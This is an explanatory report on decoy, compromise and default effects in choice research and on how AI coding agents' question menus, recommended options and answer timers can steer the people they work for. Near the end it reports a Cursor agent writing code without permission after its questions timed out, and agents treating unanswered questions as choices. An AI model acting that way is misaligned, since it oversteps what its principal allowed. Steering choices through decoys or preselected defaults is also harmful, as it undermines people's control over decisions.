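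The researchers also found no decoy effect when they described products only in words. They could reproduce the effect with materials from 1987 that gave each product a quality score and a verbal description, but it disappeared when they removed the score. A 1998 experiment with short descriptions of restaurants had reported that a decoy raised one restaurant's share from 38% to 61%, but their repeat with 200 people found no significant change.

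### Ninety-one more attempts

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 further attempts across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 produced a reliable effect. If decoys never worked, about 4 or 5 of 91 tests at the usual 5% level would still come out significant, about half of them in the wrong direction. So 11 is more than chance would give, but significantly fewer than Yang and Lynn expected from their sample sizes. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, they found effects only about as often as chance would produce them.

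Some of their menus had familiar brands. In one that Hasan and colleagues describe, people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite, with a drink called "Cola" as the decoy for Coca-Cola and one called "Refreshe" as the decoy for Sprite. Most people already know whether they prefer Coca-Cola or Sprite, and this became a central point in the reply.

### The reply from the effect's discoverers

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who reported the first decoy experiment in 1982, answered their critics in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014). They argued that the effect occurs only under certain conditions, which many of the studies that failed to find it did not meet.

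They expected a decoy to have little effect on people who already clearly prefer the target or the competitor. Someone who likes cherry and dislikes grape will not choose grape just because a weaker grape drink is also offered. For the effect to occur with restaurants, they wrote, a diner should be unsure whether a ten-point difference in ratings "is worth a $10 price difference".

People also have to notice that the target is better than the decoy. This is easy when the two score 50 and 40 on the same scale, but harder when they are two brands of cola, and some people may not agree that the target is better. In one study by Frederick and colleagues, the target was spearmint Altoids and the decoy was ginger Altoids, which some people presumably prefer.

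Strong feelings about the decoy can also undermine the decoy effect. If people like the decoy, they will choose it, and if it disgusts them, the disgust may spread to the target. A mouldy orange is worse than a fresh one, for example, but it may also remind people that oranges go mouldy.

Finally, people differ in how much weight they give each attribute. An even split between cherry and grape could mean that everyone is undecided, or that half the group loves cherry and the other half loves grape. A decoy could influence the undecided group but would probably do nothing to the divided one. Balancing the shares before adding a decoy therefore does not ensure that individuals are undecided.

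If a decoy affects only undecided people, one experiment could easily miss the effect, but the 19 studies together should have found it. Suppose 80% of people have firm tastes and a decoy raises the target's share by 30 points among the other 20%. The overall gain is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. With 130 people seeing each menu, about the size of the grape study, the standard error of the difference is also about 6 points, so one experiment could not reliably detect the gain. The 19 studies together had several thousand answers, enough to detect an average gain of 6 points, but the average change was slightly negative.

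The reply is more convincing about why the studies failed than about whether the failures matter. Frederick and colleagues had claimed that decoys work only under conditions so restrictive that a shop should not expect much from them, and the reply's list of necessary conditions does not contradict that. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) also saw a limitation in the supportive studies, which had looked only at people who were nearly indifferent between the options.

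When a decoy or compromise effect fails to appear, its defenders can always say afterwards that people must have had firm preferences. The conditions proposed for these effects are therefore useful only if researchers measure or change them before seeing the choices, as several later experiments did.

### Pictures of amounts

Researchers soon found decoy effects without printed numbers. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments in which people chose between points on a scatterplot. Two of them, about gyms and bets, gave good evidence for the effect, and the other was inconclusive. A scatterplot still shows quantities, so people can see that one point is higher than another.

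Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, expected decoys to work better with quantitative visual attributes, such as volume, than with qualitative ones, such as colour. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but they can't see that green is twice as much as red.

In the main test, about 1,500 people imagined shopping for olive oil and saw photographs of a big bottle and a small one, both full. They read that bigger bottles cost more. Some also saw a decoy, a bottle that was the same size as one of the full ones, and so cost the same, but held less oil.

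| Decoy on the menu | Chose small full bottle | Chose big full bottle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Small bottle, partly filled | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| Big bottle, partly filled | 30.1% | 69.9% |

These effects are large and are strong evidence against regularity. By the test used for Simonson's beers, the shares of the two bottles when each is the target should add up to no more than 100%, but here they add up to 150%. The table leaves out the 24 people who chose a decoy, but counting them would still leave the total above 145%, even if they had all seen the same menu.

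The effect remained when the bottles had price tags, and when they were stacked vertically with the competitor between the target and the decoy. It also appeared when people chose from a seating plan with three free seats. They wanted to sit close to two debaters on a stage, and two of the seats were each close to one debater. Making the third seat a decoy for the right seat instead of the left raised the right seat's share from 39.8% to 58.4%.

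In experiments with 6,005 adults in which the options differed in qualities such as colour, decoys reduced the target's share. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people group similar-looking options. Someone choosing between a white shirt and two blue ones may think less of blue shirts in general if one of the blue ones is badly made. When options differ in amount, people are more likely to contrast them, so a full bottle looks fuller next to a half-empty one.

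This distinction accounts for many of the failures in 2014, including jelly beans, films and brands of water. It explains the television result less well. Brendl and colleagues count image resolution as a quantitative attribute, and the television photographs differed in resolution as well as colour, yet the decoy did not help. They acknowledge that a visible amount is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect.

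### When a decoy hurts the target

In 2018 Mikhail Spektor, David Kellen and Jared Hotaling reported reliable repulsion effects in *When the Good Looks Bad*, which asked people to judge the sizes of shapes. The shapes had no mould or bad taste that could spread from the decoy to the target. The effect might still have been peculiar to judging sizes, so for *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice* (2022), Spektor, Kellen and Klauer gave 55 people a similar task with money at stake.

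Each option was a pair of partly filled bars, one horizontal and one vertical. In one session, each pair stood for a gamble with two equally likely prizes, each ranging from nothing for an empty bar to €2 for a full one. In another, participants had to pick the option with the greatest total filled length. Each session had 700 rounds, and participants could earn a bonus of up to €4. In both sessions, participants chose the target less often than the competitor when the decoy was close to the target.

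The researchers also tracked where people looked and found that participants mostly compared whole options. The repulsion effect was weaker in people who more often compared one attribute across options, for example by looking from one horizontal bar to the next. This fits the idea that a decoy helps when people compare attribute by attribute, though people who look that way may differ in other respects.

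Another explanation, from Rath and Marupudi's *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect*, is that these decoys were too easy to compare with the competitor. Suppose the target's bars are worth €1.80 and €0.90, the competitor's €0.90 and €1.80, and the decoy's €1.80 and €0.70. Only the target dominates the decoy, because it matches the decoy on the first bar and beats it on the second. But all the bars are in euros, so a participant can add them up. The target and competitor both total €2.70 and the decoy totals €2.50, so the decoy is obviously worse than both and gives no reason to prefer the target over the competitor.

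To test this, they used two attributes that are harder to combine. Thirty people looked at black discs, described as pieces of an alloy, each with its price printed in the middle. They had to find the disc with the lowest price per unit of area. The target and competitor were equally good value, but one was twice as big and twice as expensive as the other. The target got 59% of the choices that didn't go to the decoy, compared with the 50% expected without an effect. The decoy therefore worked even though people had to judge area by eye.

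In their other experiment, 55 people compared sets of three fractions. People can easily see that 12/35 is smaller than 17/35, but comparing 12/35 with 41/89 is much harder. The target's share was 54.5% when the decoy was easy to compare with the target and hard to compare with the competitor. The share was 50.7%, which is close to no effect, when the decoy was equally easy to compare with both.

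This is useful evidence because the researchers changed one of the proposed conditions while keeping the options numerical. The difference is only 3.8 percentage points, and the choices in both experiments had right answers, so the results may reveal little about matters of taste. They suggest that numbers help by making some comparisons easy and others hard, as the ride-quality scores did in 1982, and aren't essential in themselves.

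The same reasoning applies to the database plans. If the firm has already worked out what a day of delay and an hour of downtime cost it, the principal can compare all three plans in dollars. The 7-day plan should then have much less effect on the choice.

### Layout, order and a large test

The layout of a menu can affect which comparisons people make. In 2019 Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen presented products as bar graphs in two layouts. One made it easy to compare all the options on the same attribute, and the other encouraged people to consider each option as a whole. The decoy effect appeared only in the first layout.

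Later results were less consistent. According to Hasan and colleagues, further experiments by Cataldo and Cohen with numbers instead of graphs found either no decoy effect overall or a weak one. In 2023 Yanjun Liu and Jennifer Trueblood asked people to choose between tasks described by numbers for difficulty and length. They found a weak repulsion effect in every layout they tried. A decoy may therefore fail even when options are described by numbers that people can easily compare.

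Hasan and colleagues tried to settle these disagreements with one large experiment, and a journal reviewed their methods before they collected the data. About 2,000 people chose among three versions of each of six products, including highlighters, laptops and cars. Each person saw the products once as numbers in a table and once as bar graphs. The layout grouped the figures by attribute for half of the people and by option for the other half. The researchers also varied the order of the target, competitor and decoy.

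For each product, a computer randomly chose which of the two main options would be the target, meaning the one with the decoy. Existing preferences therefore cancel out in the target's average share. If 70% of people prefer one laptop and decoys do nothing, the target gets 70% when it is that laptop and 30% when it is the other, which averages 50%. An average above 50% is then evidence of a decoy effect.

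The decoy effect was robust across conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on the layout. The target's share was about 62% for walking shoes. In an earlier experiment, it was 64% for almost the same shoes and about 80% for highlighters and paper towels. In Cataldo and Cohen's 2019 experiments, it was as low as 50% and 55%. Because these shares vary so much, an average decoy effect would not be much help in predicting what people will choose from a new menu.

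This is the best evidence that decoys still work under favourable conditions, and it comes from people who were not chosen for being undecided. But participants earned 50 cents for answering 12 questions and received none of the products. They also had no brands, photographs or past experience to judge the products by.

### Diamonds and soft drinks

A shop is a harder test because customers spend their own money and usually see many more than three options. *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (2020), by Chunhua Wu and Koray Cosguner, uses diamond sales data from a large online jewellery retailer. Diamonds suit a study of decoys because sellers grade them on standard scales, such as weight and colour, so it is clear when one diamond dominates another.

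They estimated that shoppers noticed such a relation only 11% to 25% of the time. When shoppers did notice, the dominating diamond sold at 1.8 to 3.2 times its usual rate. Suppose 20% of shoppers notice and buy at 2.5 times the usual rate, while the rest buy at the usual rate. Overall sales then run at

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3

times the usual rate. An effect that more than doubles sales among those who notice becomes a 30% increase in the whole market. Wu and Cosguner estimated that decoys added about 14% to the retailer's gross profit.

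These figures come from a statistical model of when each diamond sold, so nobody directly observed what shoppers noticed. A diamond that dominates others is also likely to be good value, which would make it sell quickly even without a decoy effect. A randomised experiment would separate the two explanations more reliably than the model does. Even so, the result fits the 2014 reply well. Most shoppers on a website with thousands of diamonds will never see the target next to its decoy, but the comparison is hard to miss on a menu of three options.

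*Using Extremeness Aversion to Fight Obesity* (2008), by Kathryn Sharpe, Richard Staelin and Joel Huber, reports three studies in which people chose soft drinks from menus with different sets of sizes. They tended to choose a larger drink when the menu lost its smallest size or gained a new largest one. A customer who always takes the middle cup, like the saver who always takes the middle portfolio, ends up with more when the sizes on offer go up. Each participant saw several menus, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices across menus instead of comparing different groups.

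Some of this movement is unavoidable, since a person who wanted the smallest cup has to take something else once it is gone. The menus that add a larger size are better evidence because they keep every earlier cup. They are also the closest match to adding plan C to the migration menu.

The 2014 dispute was about decoys, and none of the 38 studies tested middle options, so those failures don't necessarily apply to the compromise effect. But the two effects seem to be related. Hasan and colleagues cite experiments in which they often occurred together, and others in which changing the layout altered the compromise effect even though the options were numerical.

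### When to expect each effect

A decoy is most likely to help its target when the menu is short and people can see at once that the target is better than the decoy. It is also more likely to help when people have no firm preference between the target and the competitor and no easy way to convert one attribute into the other. A decoy is likely to have little effect when people know the options well or when the descriptions use only words or qualities such as flavour. It may even reduce the target's share if people see the target and decoy as members of one bad group, or if the decoy is obviously worse than every other option.

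For the compromise effect to occur, people have to recognise that the options lie in order along a tradeoff and be unsure where on it they want to be. They don't have to notice that one option beats another. Simonson and Tversky found that the middle option also has to be reasonable value, and that when price is one of the attributes, people may avoid the cheapest option but not the most expensive one.

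A question from an AI agent often meets these conditions. It may have three options, each described by a line of text and a few figures, such as a number of days and a percentage chance of downtime. The principal may never have faced the decision before, and may be asking the agent because they don't know how to make the tradeoff. Such a question resembles the early experiments with beers and gambles much more than it resembles a Kool-Aid tasting.

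That resemblance is a reason to expect decoy and compromise effects in such menus, but this is only an inference, because the experiments and sales data described here come from menus that researchers or shops put together. A principal can ask an agent questions, may have a deadline that settles the matter, and will have to live with the result. The agent might also write "slower and a little riskier" instead of giving figures, which would make the menu more like the ones with verbal descriptions, where decoys failed. A direct test would have agents put the same real decision to many principals, with a computer randomly choosing whether each menu includes the 7-day plan, a decoy for plan A, or neither.

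## 2014 to 2026: default effects are measured again

Researchers kept finding that more people end up with an option when it is the default, and the default effect never came into serious doubt as the decoy effect did in 2014. Later research mainly measured how much the effect varies between settings and how much of it remains after several years.

### An average over 58 comparisons

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out version of a choice, in which people got something unless they refused it, with an opt-in version, in which they got it only if they asked. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it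 by an average of 27 percentage points.

This is the gap between two opposite defaults, such as preselecting B and preselecting A, because the researchers left out studies that compared a default only with a forced choice.

Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. The results varied a great deal, and sampling error could explain only about 2% of the variation. The average is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular new default will do.

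Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions and smaller ones on environmental decisions. They also worked better when people were likely to see the default as advice from whoever set it, or as the status quo. This fits the experiments on implied advice and reference points described earlier. But the finding comes from comparing different studies, and those in which the default looks like advice may differ from the others in many other ways.

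Time pressure also seems to matter. In the four experiments of *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), defaults that favoured taking an action had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. In Pettibone's experiment, by contrast, decoy and compromise effects were weaker under time pressure. A principal who answers between two meetings may therefore be more easily influenced by a ticked box, but less easily by a decoy, than one who studies the menu.

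### Are studies missing?

An average of published studies will be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this by plotting each effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the average, so a gap on one side suggests some are missing. They estimated that eight comparisons were missing, all with large effects, and adding these raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. A second test found no significant asymmetry.

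It would be odd for researchers to hide their most impressive results, so the plot is more likely uneven because defaults work better in some settings than others. This variation makes such tests hard to interpret, and the researchers themselves advised caution for this reason.

A wider dispute followed in 2022 over nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options and incentives alone. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and about 0.6 for defaults. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with models that allow for unpublished studies and found an average of 0.04.

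That figure covers all kinds of nudge, including reminders and clearer information. Maier and colleagues did not estimate defaults separately. They grouped defaults with other changes to the structure of a decision, such as changing how much effort an option takes, and found that the evidence did not settle whether this group had an effect on average. So their reply gives a good reason to distrust the 0.6, but it does not show that defaults fail.

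Unpublished failures are also much less plausible as an explanation for the evidence from employers. A few of them could mean that the typical effect is smaller than it looks, but they could not have produced such large gains in participation at one company after another. The more serious problem was that most of the retirement studies measured whether people joined a plan and how much they contributed while they worked for the employer, not how much they had saved when they left.

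### Nine companies, five years

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, measured how much of the default effect was left. Several of these economists had done much of the early research on automatic enrolment. They began with 86 automatic savings policies that American companies had introduced between 2003 and 2011, and kept the nine that applied only to new employees, were not added to for five years, and had adequate records.

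Four of the nine companies introduced automatic enrolment. Two already had it and added auto-escalation, and three introduced both together. At each company, the researchers compared employees hired in the year after the change with those hired in the year before, as Madrian and Shea had done. The first group had 62,430 people and the second had 55,937.

They converted each person's savings into the constant contribution rate that would have left the same amount in retirement accounts. Suppose an employee earns $40,000 a year, contributes 3% of pay for two years, and gets a matching 3% from the employer. Ignoring investment returns, the account then holds $4,800. Many employers let people keep the match only after a certain length of service, a rule known as vesting. If the employee leaves before then, $2,400 remains, and withdrawing half of that leaves $1,200. Contributing 1.5% of pay with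 no match and no withdrawals would also have left $1,200, so the employee's equivalent rate is 1.5%.

The researchers assumed a 5% annual return for everyone so that a good or bad year in the stock market would not affect the comparison. They then added one correction at a time. The table shows the average gain in the equivalent rate, as a percentage of income, after adjusting for differences in pay, age, sex and length of service.

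| Calculation | Automatic enrolment | Auto-escalation added later | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project from the first year, assuming 85% accept increases | not applicable | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| Use actual acceptance of the first increase | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Use contributions over five years | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Subtract unvested matches | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Subtract withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

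Averaged over all nine companies, the gain falls from 2.6% of income to 0.6%, a reduction of 77%.

### Many people refuse the increases

The 85% in the first row comes from a 2013 study by Benartzi, Ehud Peleg and Thaler, who found that about 85% of employees stayed in auto-escalation when it was the default. But at nearly all the companies they studied, the records ended before the first increase was due, so employees still had time to opt out.

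The newer study's much lower acceptance rate of 40% is for employees who were still at the five companies with auto-escalation when the first increase was due. Using actual acceptance lowers the gain at companies that added auto-escalation later by 1 percentage point, which is well over half of the total correction for that policy.

In a larger set of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. These figures understate employees' willingness to accept, because the researchers counted people who already saved at or above the plan's maximum default rate as not accepting. Among those below the maximum, 54% accepted the first increase and 39% the third. Acceptance of the first increase ranged from 14% to 87% across the plans.

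A high default rate can also drive people away. Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan with a default contribution of 12% of pay. After a year, 25% of employees were still at the default, compared with about half in plans with lower default rates. The employer matched only contributions above 12%, so contributing exactly 12% was probably a poor choice for most people. Employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than their contribution rate would have suggested, so a bad default may do the most harm to people with the least money to spare.

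### People without the default catch up

The third row of the table uses what people contributed over five years instead of projections from the first year. Employees who had to sign up raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically, which closed part of the gap between the two groups, as in the earlier studies of participation.

Similarly, contributions grew only slightly faster among employees with auto-escalation than among those without it. Choi and colleagues concluded that most people who accepted the increases would have raised their contributions at about the same pace anyway. A scheduled increase from 3% to 4% can make the default look successful even when the employee would have made the same change that spring without it.

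Savers were also less passive than they are in many models of defaults. At the companies that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month, and about a third had changed it at least three times.

### Changing jobs

Most early studies measured the effect among people who were still with the company. But many new employees soon leave. In Vanguard-run plans with automatic features, 29% of them had left their employer within a year and 52% within three years. Some leave before automatic enrolment begins, so it cannot affect them.

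Changing jobs also sends people back to the start of auto-escalation. In a plan that starts at 3% and adds 1 point each year up to 10%, someone who stays at the same company and accepts every increase contributes an average of 6.5% over the first eight years. Someone who also accepts every increase but changes jobs every two years, always to a company with the same plan, contributes 3%, 4%, 3%, 4% and so on, for an average of 3.5%.

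People who leave early may also lose their employer's contributions. At four of the nine companies, employees kept none of the match unless they stayed for more than three years. Counting only the money employees were entitled to keep lowers the gain from automatic enrolment from 1.84% to 1.48% of income.

### Taking the money out

Withdrawals reduce the estimated gain from automatic enrolment more than any other correction. On average, employees took 42% of their balance in cash when they left. If everyone had withdrawn the same fraction, the gain would have fallen from 1.48% to about 0.86%. It actually fell to 0.62%, because automatically enrolled employees were more likely to leave with small balances, which people cash out more often.

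The law contributed to this by letting employers close accounts that held less than $1,000 and send the employee a cheque, unless the employee asked to move the money to another retirement account. More than 90% of the money in these small accounts left the retirement system, so this second default, the cheque, was counteracting the first.

This could easily happen at Company A. Its default contribution was 2% of income, which it matched in full, and its new employees earned about $23,400 on average. An employee on the average salary who kept the default would save roughly $940 in a year, including the match, which is just under the threshold. About 80% of employees left within five years. Automatic enrolment at the company raised saving by 0.80% of income before withdrawals, but by only 0.17% after them.

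The employees a savings default influences most at first may also be especially likely to spend the money later. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Present Bias Causes and Then Dissipates Auto-enrollment Savings Effects*, model savers who give too much weight to the present. In the model, these people put off opting out, so they save while they are employed. When they leave their jobs and the money becomes easier to reach, the same bias leads them to spend it.

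### How reliable is the 0.6%?

The estimate for automatic enrolment has hardly changed between versions of the study. *Do Automatic Savings Policies Actually Increase Savings?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2023) covered eight companies. The August 2024 version, which NBER summarised, covered nine and reported gains of 0.6% of income from automatic enrolment, 0.3% from auto-escalation and 0.8% from both. The December 2024 version, used in the table, lowers the auto-escalation figure to 0.2% and leaves the others unchanged.

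The estimate for auto-escalation is less certain than those small revisions suggest. It rests on two companies, and without the adjustment for pay and other characteristics it would be 0.7%. At one company, employees hired after the change earned about 14% more than those hired before it, so they would probably have saved more anyway. Acceptance may also be higher elsewhere. Vanguard reported that about 60% of its savers accepted each of the first three increases. At those rates, the gain would be 0.9% for auto-escalation and 1.1% for both policies together, if none of the extra people who accepted would have raised their contributions on their own.

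Gains also ranged from 0.1% to 1.4% among the four companies that introduced only automatic enrolment. The averages assume that people who leave will join a company with the same plan and behave as they did before. Other choices, however, raise the estimates. For example, the researchers counted money moved to another retirement account as saved for good, although some people will spend it.

In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Taha Choukhmane used records from over 100 American plans and a representative British survey. Automatic enrolment had the expected large effects after 12 months, but by 36 months the average increase in saving was modest. It still made savings much less unequal. Choukhmane also found that automatic enrolment at one job can make people less likely to save at their next job if they have to sign up there.

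A gain of 0.6% of income is still worth having. It is $300 a year for someone earning $50,000, and at the four companies it was about a fifth of what employees had saved without automatic enrolment. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *The Edlin factor strikes again*, quotes a reader who thought that overstating the effect fourfold was serious, and includes the reply that a quarter of the claimed effect is not zero. Choi told Fortune (2024) that the policies still pass a cost-benefit test.

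A withdrawal is also not always a failure. Someone between jobs may need $900 now more than they will at 67. The study measures how much money stays in retirement accounts, so it doesn't show whether people are better off.

### Do people save less elsewhere?

Even money that stays in a retirement account may not be new saving. A person can contribute an extra $100 a month and then put $100 less into an ordinary savings account, or borrow $100 more.

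In 2014 Raj Chetty and colleagues used records covering the population of Denmark to study how compulsory pension saving affects people's wealth. They estimated that an extra 100 kroner of compulsory contributions raised wealth by about 70 kroner, because people offset the other 30 by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more. They classified about 85% of people as passive savers, who did little to undo contributions made on their behalf. Because these contributions were compulsory, people may respond differently to a default they can refuse.

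*Borrowing to Save?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found that automatic enrolment had no significant effect on credit scores, financial distress, or debt excluding car loans and mortgages. In 2024 a team with several of the same members used a much larger sample from Britain and found that extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the new pension savings. This is within the margin of error of the earlier result, so the two studies don't conflict. People enrolled automatically were also more likely to have a mortgage and less likely to get into financial distress, which doesn't fit well with the idea that automatic enrolment leads savers into harmful debt.

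Together, these studies suggest that most of the money in the pension is new saving. The offsets are much smaller than the losses from withdrawals in the United States.

### Saving for emergencies in Britain

British employers have also tried defaults for savings that people can spend at any time. Berk, Beshears and colleagues (2024) found in *Employer-Based Short-Term Savings Accounts* that when employees had to sign up for an account, no more than 0.7% of those eligible ever activated one.

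Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings*, report four experiments. The first randomly assigned nearly 8,000 new users of a financial app, all employees of a care-home operator or a retail group, to three groups. One group had to sign up to save. The second, the active-choice group, had to say whether they wanted to save before they could continue. The app enrolled the third group at £40 a month unless they opted out. The second experiment compared people hired by a waste-management company before and after it introduced automatic enrolment, also at £40 a month. In another, the app showed half of about 44,500 people a slider already set to £20, which they could move to any amount, including zero.

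| Design | Months | In the scheme, compared with having to sign up | Average balance, compared with having to sign up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment, app | 12 | 62% against 19% | £146 against £33 |
| Active choice, app | 12 | 3 points higher | £10 lower |
| Automatic enrolment, waste company | 24 | 41% against 1% | £167 against £3 |
| Slider set to £20, app | 4 | 22 points higher | £16 against £3 |

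The active choice had almost no lasting effect, while the slider had a substantial one. The slider was a default by the definitions used here, because £20 was already selected, and more than half of the people who saved kept that amount. Berk and colleagues call it an improved active choice because people had to respond before they could continue. The two designs also differed in other ways, and the app tested them on employees of different companies, so the preset amount may not explain the whole difference.

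Balances were much smaller than participation alone would suggest. If 62% of a group saved £40 a month for a year and withdrew nothing, the average balance across the group would be about £298. The actual average was £146. By then, 74% of automatically enrolled savers had withdrawn money at least once, and after six months a typical withdrawal took about three-quarters of the balance. At the waste company, 41% of employees were still in the scheme after two years, but only 26% had a growing balance that month.

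These accounts are meant to give people money when they need it, so withdrawals are partly a sign that the scheme works. A better test is whether the savings replaced expensive alternatives. The app also let employees draw part of their pay early for £1.75 a time, and automatic enrolment did not make them do this less often. Their savings were rarely large enough to cover the pay they drew early.

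At the waste company, automatic enrolment in the savings scheme did not reduce participation in the pension. But after a year, the enrolled employees owed the credit union that held their savings £134 more on average than those hired earlier, roughly as much as the default had added to their savings. This comparison is weak, because only three of the earlier employees had a loan. The new savers may also have replaced loans from other lenders, since joining the scheme gave them access to the credit union's loans.

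Automatic enrolment had less effect after the app added a small obstacle, a check of savers' identities. Before the checks, it raised participation by 43 to 56 percentage points over having to sign up, and active choice did little better than having to sign up. After the checks began, automatic enrolment raised participation by only 19 to 28 points over active choice in the first nine months.

### Sweden's default fund

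The Swedish pension system shows that a first answer can also last a very long time. In 2000 Sweden began letting workers choose from more than 450 funds for part of their compulsory pension contributions. The government created a default fund for people who did not choose, but also ran a large advertising campaign encouraging them to pick their own, and about two-thirds did. After the campaign ended, nearly all new savers went into the default fund.

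In a 2018 study, Henrik Cronqvist, Richard Thaler and Frank Yu followed up on these savers. Most who had started in the default fund were still there about 16 years later, and hardly any of those who had picked their own funds in 2000 had moved to the default. Both the default and the encouragement to ignore it affected savers long after the advertising stopped.

Satisfaction probably explains some of this. The default fund was cheap and widely diversified, so many people had no good reason to leave. The two groups were also self-selected, and someone who picks their own funds may want to keep doing so. Still, savers kept their original arrangement through 16 years of changes in the markets and their own lives, which is hard to explain without considerable inertia.

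The Swedish and American results differ partly because American savers had more occasions to reconsider. An American who changes jobs has to decide what to do with the old account, can usually take the cash, and starts again under a new employer's default. A Swede who changes jobs keeps the same pension account and can't withdraw the money before retirement, so changing jobs doesn't require a new decision.

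The effect of a preselected plan may therefore depend on what happens after the principal accepts it. If the agent has to check again before each stage of the migration, the principal may correct an answer they gave without much thought, and the default could affect the outcome much less than it affected the first answer. If the agent moves all the records that night and deletes the old database, the principal has no later chance to catch up or opt out, so the first answer settles the outcome.

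## 2020 to 2026: software and AI agents begin to write the menus

An AI agent writes a new menu for each decision and may never reuse it, unlike an employer who gives thousands of staff the same enrolment form. The clearest examples are coding agents, which read and edit a software project's files and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both ask the user a multiple-choice question partway through a task. In January, GitHub (2026) added a similar tool to its Copilot command-line agent so that it can ask about scope and design before writing any code.

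### The question tools

Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of an agent that needs to know which database to use for a new project. The model calls a tool named AskUserQuestion and writes the question and all the options itself. One call can contain one to four questions, each with two to four options. A developer who builds an application on Claude Code decides how to display the questions but can't add their own to the same flow. The agent stops work until the user answers, however long that takes.

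A menu needs at least three options to contain a decoy or a middle option, and four are enough for both. On a menu of plans A, B and C and the 7-day plan, B is the middle option and the 7-day plan is its decoy. The limit keeps menus short, but people are also more likely to notice that one option beats another when the menu is short.

Anthropic advises developers to add an "Other" choice that accepts free text, because the model's options won't always cover what users want. In its sample program, a user can type a number to pick an option or type anything else, such as "i don't know". This helps users who already have a different plan in mind, but it probably helps less if they don't know what else is possible, because they still have to compare the options the model wrote.

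Some choices may never reach a menu. An agent can hand part of its task to a subagent, a second agent that works under it, and subagents in Claude Code can't use the question tool.

### Recommended answers and silence

OpenAI develops Codex in public, and its *Codex App Server* lists openai/codex on GitHub as the official repository. The January 2026 versions of the question tool described here come from a public copy of that repository. The tool changed several times in 2026, so the current version may differ.

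*Feat: request user input tool* (Rao, 2026) added a tool on 19 January that let a model ask the user one to three questions, preferably one, with two or three mutually exclusive options each. Every option had a label of one to five words and a short sentence about its effect or tradeoff. The model was to list its recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to the label.

If users choose that option more often, the label, the position or both could be responsible. The two always go together, so researchers can't separate their effects using ordinary usage records. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire had the same problem, because the option already in place always came first. A researcher could separate the effects of label and position by sometimes listing the recommended option second.

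The label at least lets a Codex user see that the model recommends an option, and ask why. In the experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, people had to infer from a default what the policymaker thought they should do.

OpenAI's *plan prompt*, a later version apparently from late January, went further. It contains the instructions for plan mode, in which the agent explores a project and asks questions but must not change its files. OpenAI told the model to look up facts itself and to ask early about preferences and tradeoffs, offering two to four options and a recommended default. If the user didn't answer, the model was to proceed with the recommended option and record it as an assumption in the final plan.

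This made the recommended option a default. But the same instructions defined preferences as things the model could not discover by exploring the project. In the migration example, the agent can count the records, but the firm's Friday deadline may not appear anywhere in the code. When the principal doesn't answer, the agent has to guess information like the deadline.

The harm is limited because nothing in the project changes during plan mode, and the plan lists the assumption, so the principal has a second chance to object. But they may miss it, since the plan also had to include file paths, function names, test cases and step-by-step edits.

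In *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX* (2026), a code change of 28 January, OpenAI added a warning for users who tried to submit with questions unanswered. The warning showed how many were unanswered and offered "Proceed" and "Go back", with "Proceed" as the default. If the plan-mode instructions also applied, a user who skipped three questions and confirmed would get the recommended option for each.

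### Sixty seconds to answer

By July, some Codex questions also had a time limit, an optional setting that the model could attach. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, describes questions that could resolve automatically after 60 seconds and explains how to prevent this. On 31 July, users were still asking OpenAI for a simple way to switch the limit off. Todd Mercer is a pen name used by a company that sells tools for agents. Its account is reasonable evidence that the timer existed, but it doesn't show how often questions timed out.

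A similar problem occurred in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the forum thread *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user of a February 2026 version reported that the agent had written code without permission when its questions expired. A reply called this a known issue and suggested answering before the timeout.

A timer can produce a large default effect without influencing anyone who reads the question. Suppose the principal is away from the keyboard for half of the agent's questions, and chooses B 40% of the time when present, whatever the agent recommends. If B takes effect when time runs out, its share is

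0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

If A takes effect instead, B's share is 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 40% = 20%. The default effect is 50 percentage points, all of it from questions the principal never answered. An agent that treats these defaults as the principal's choices will badly misjudge what the principal wants.

### Questions that wait while the agent works

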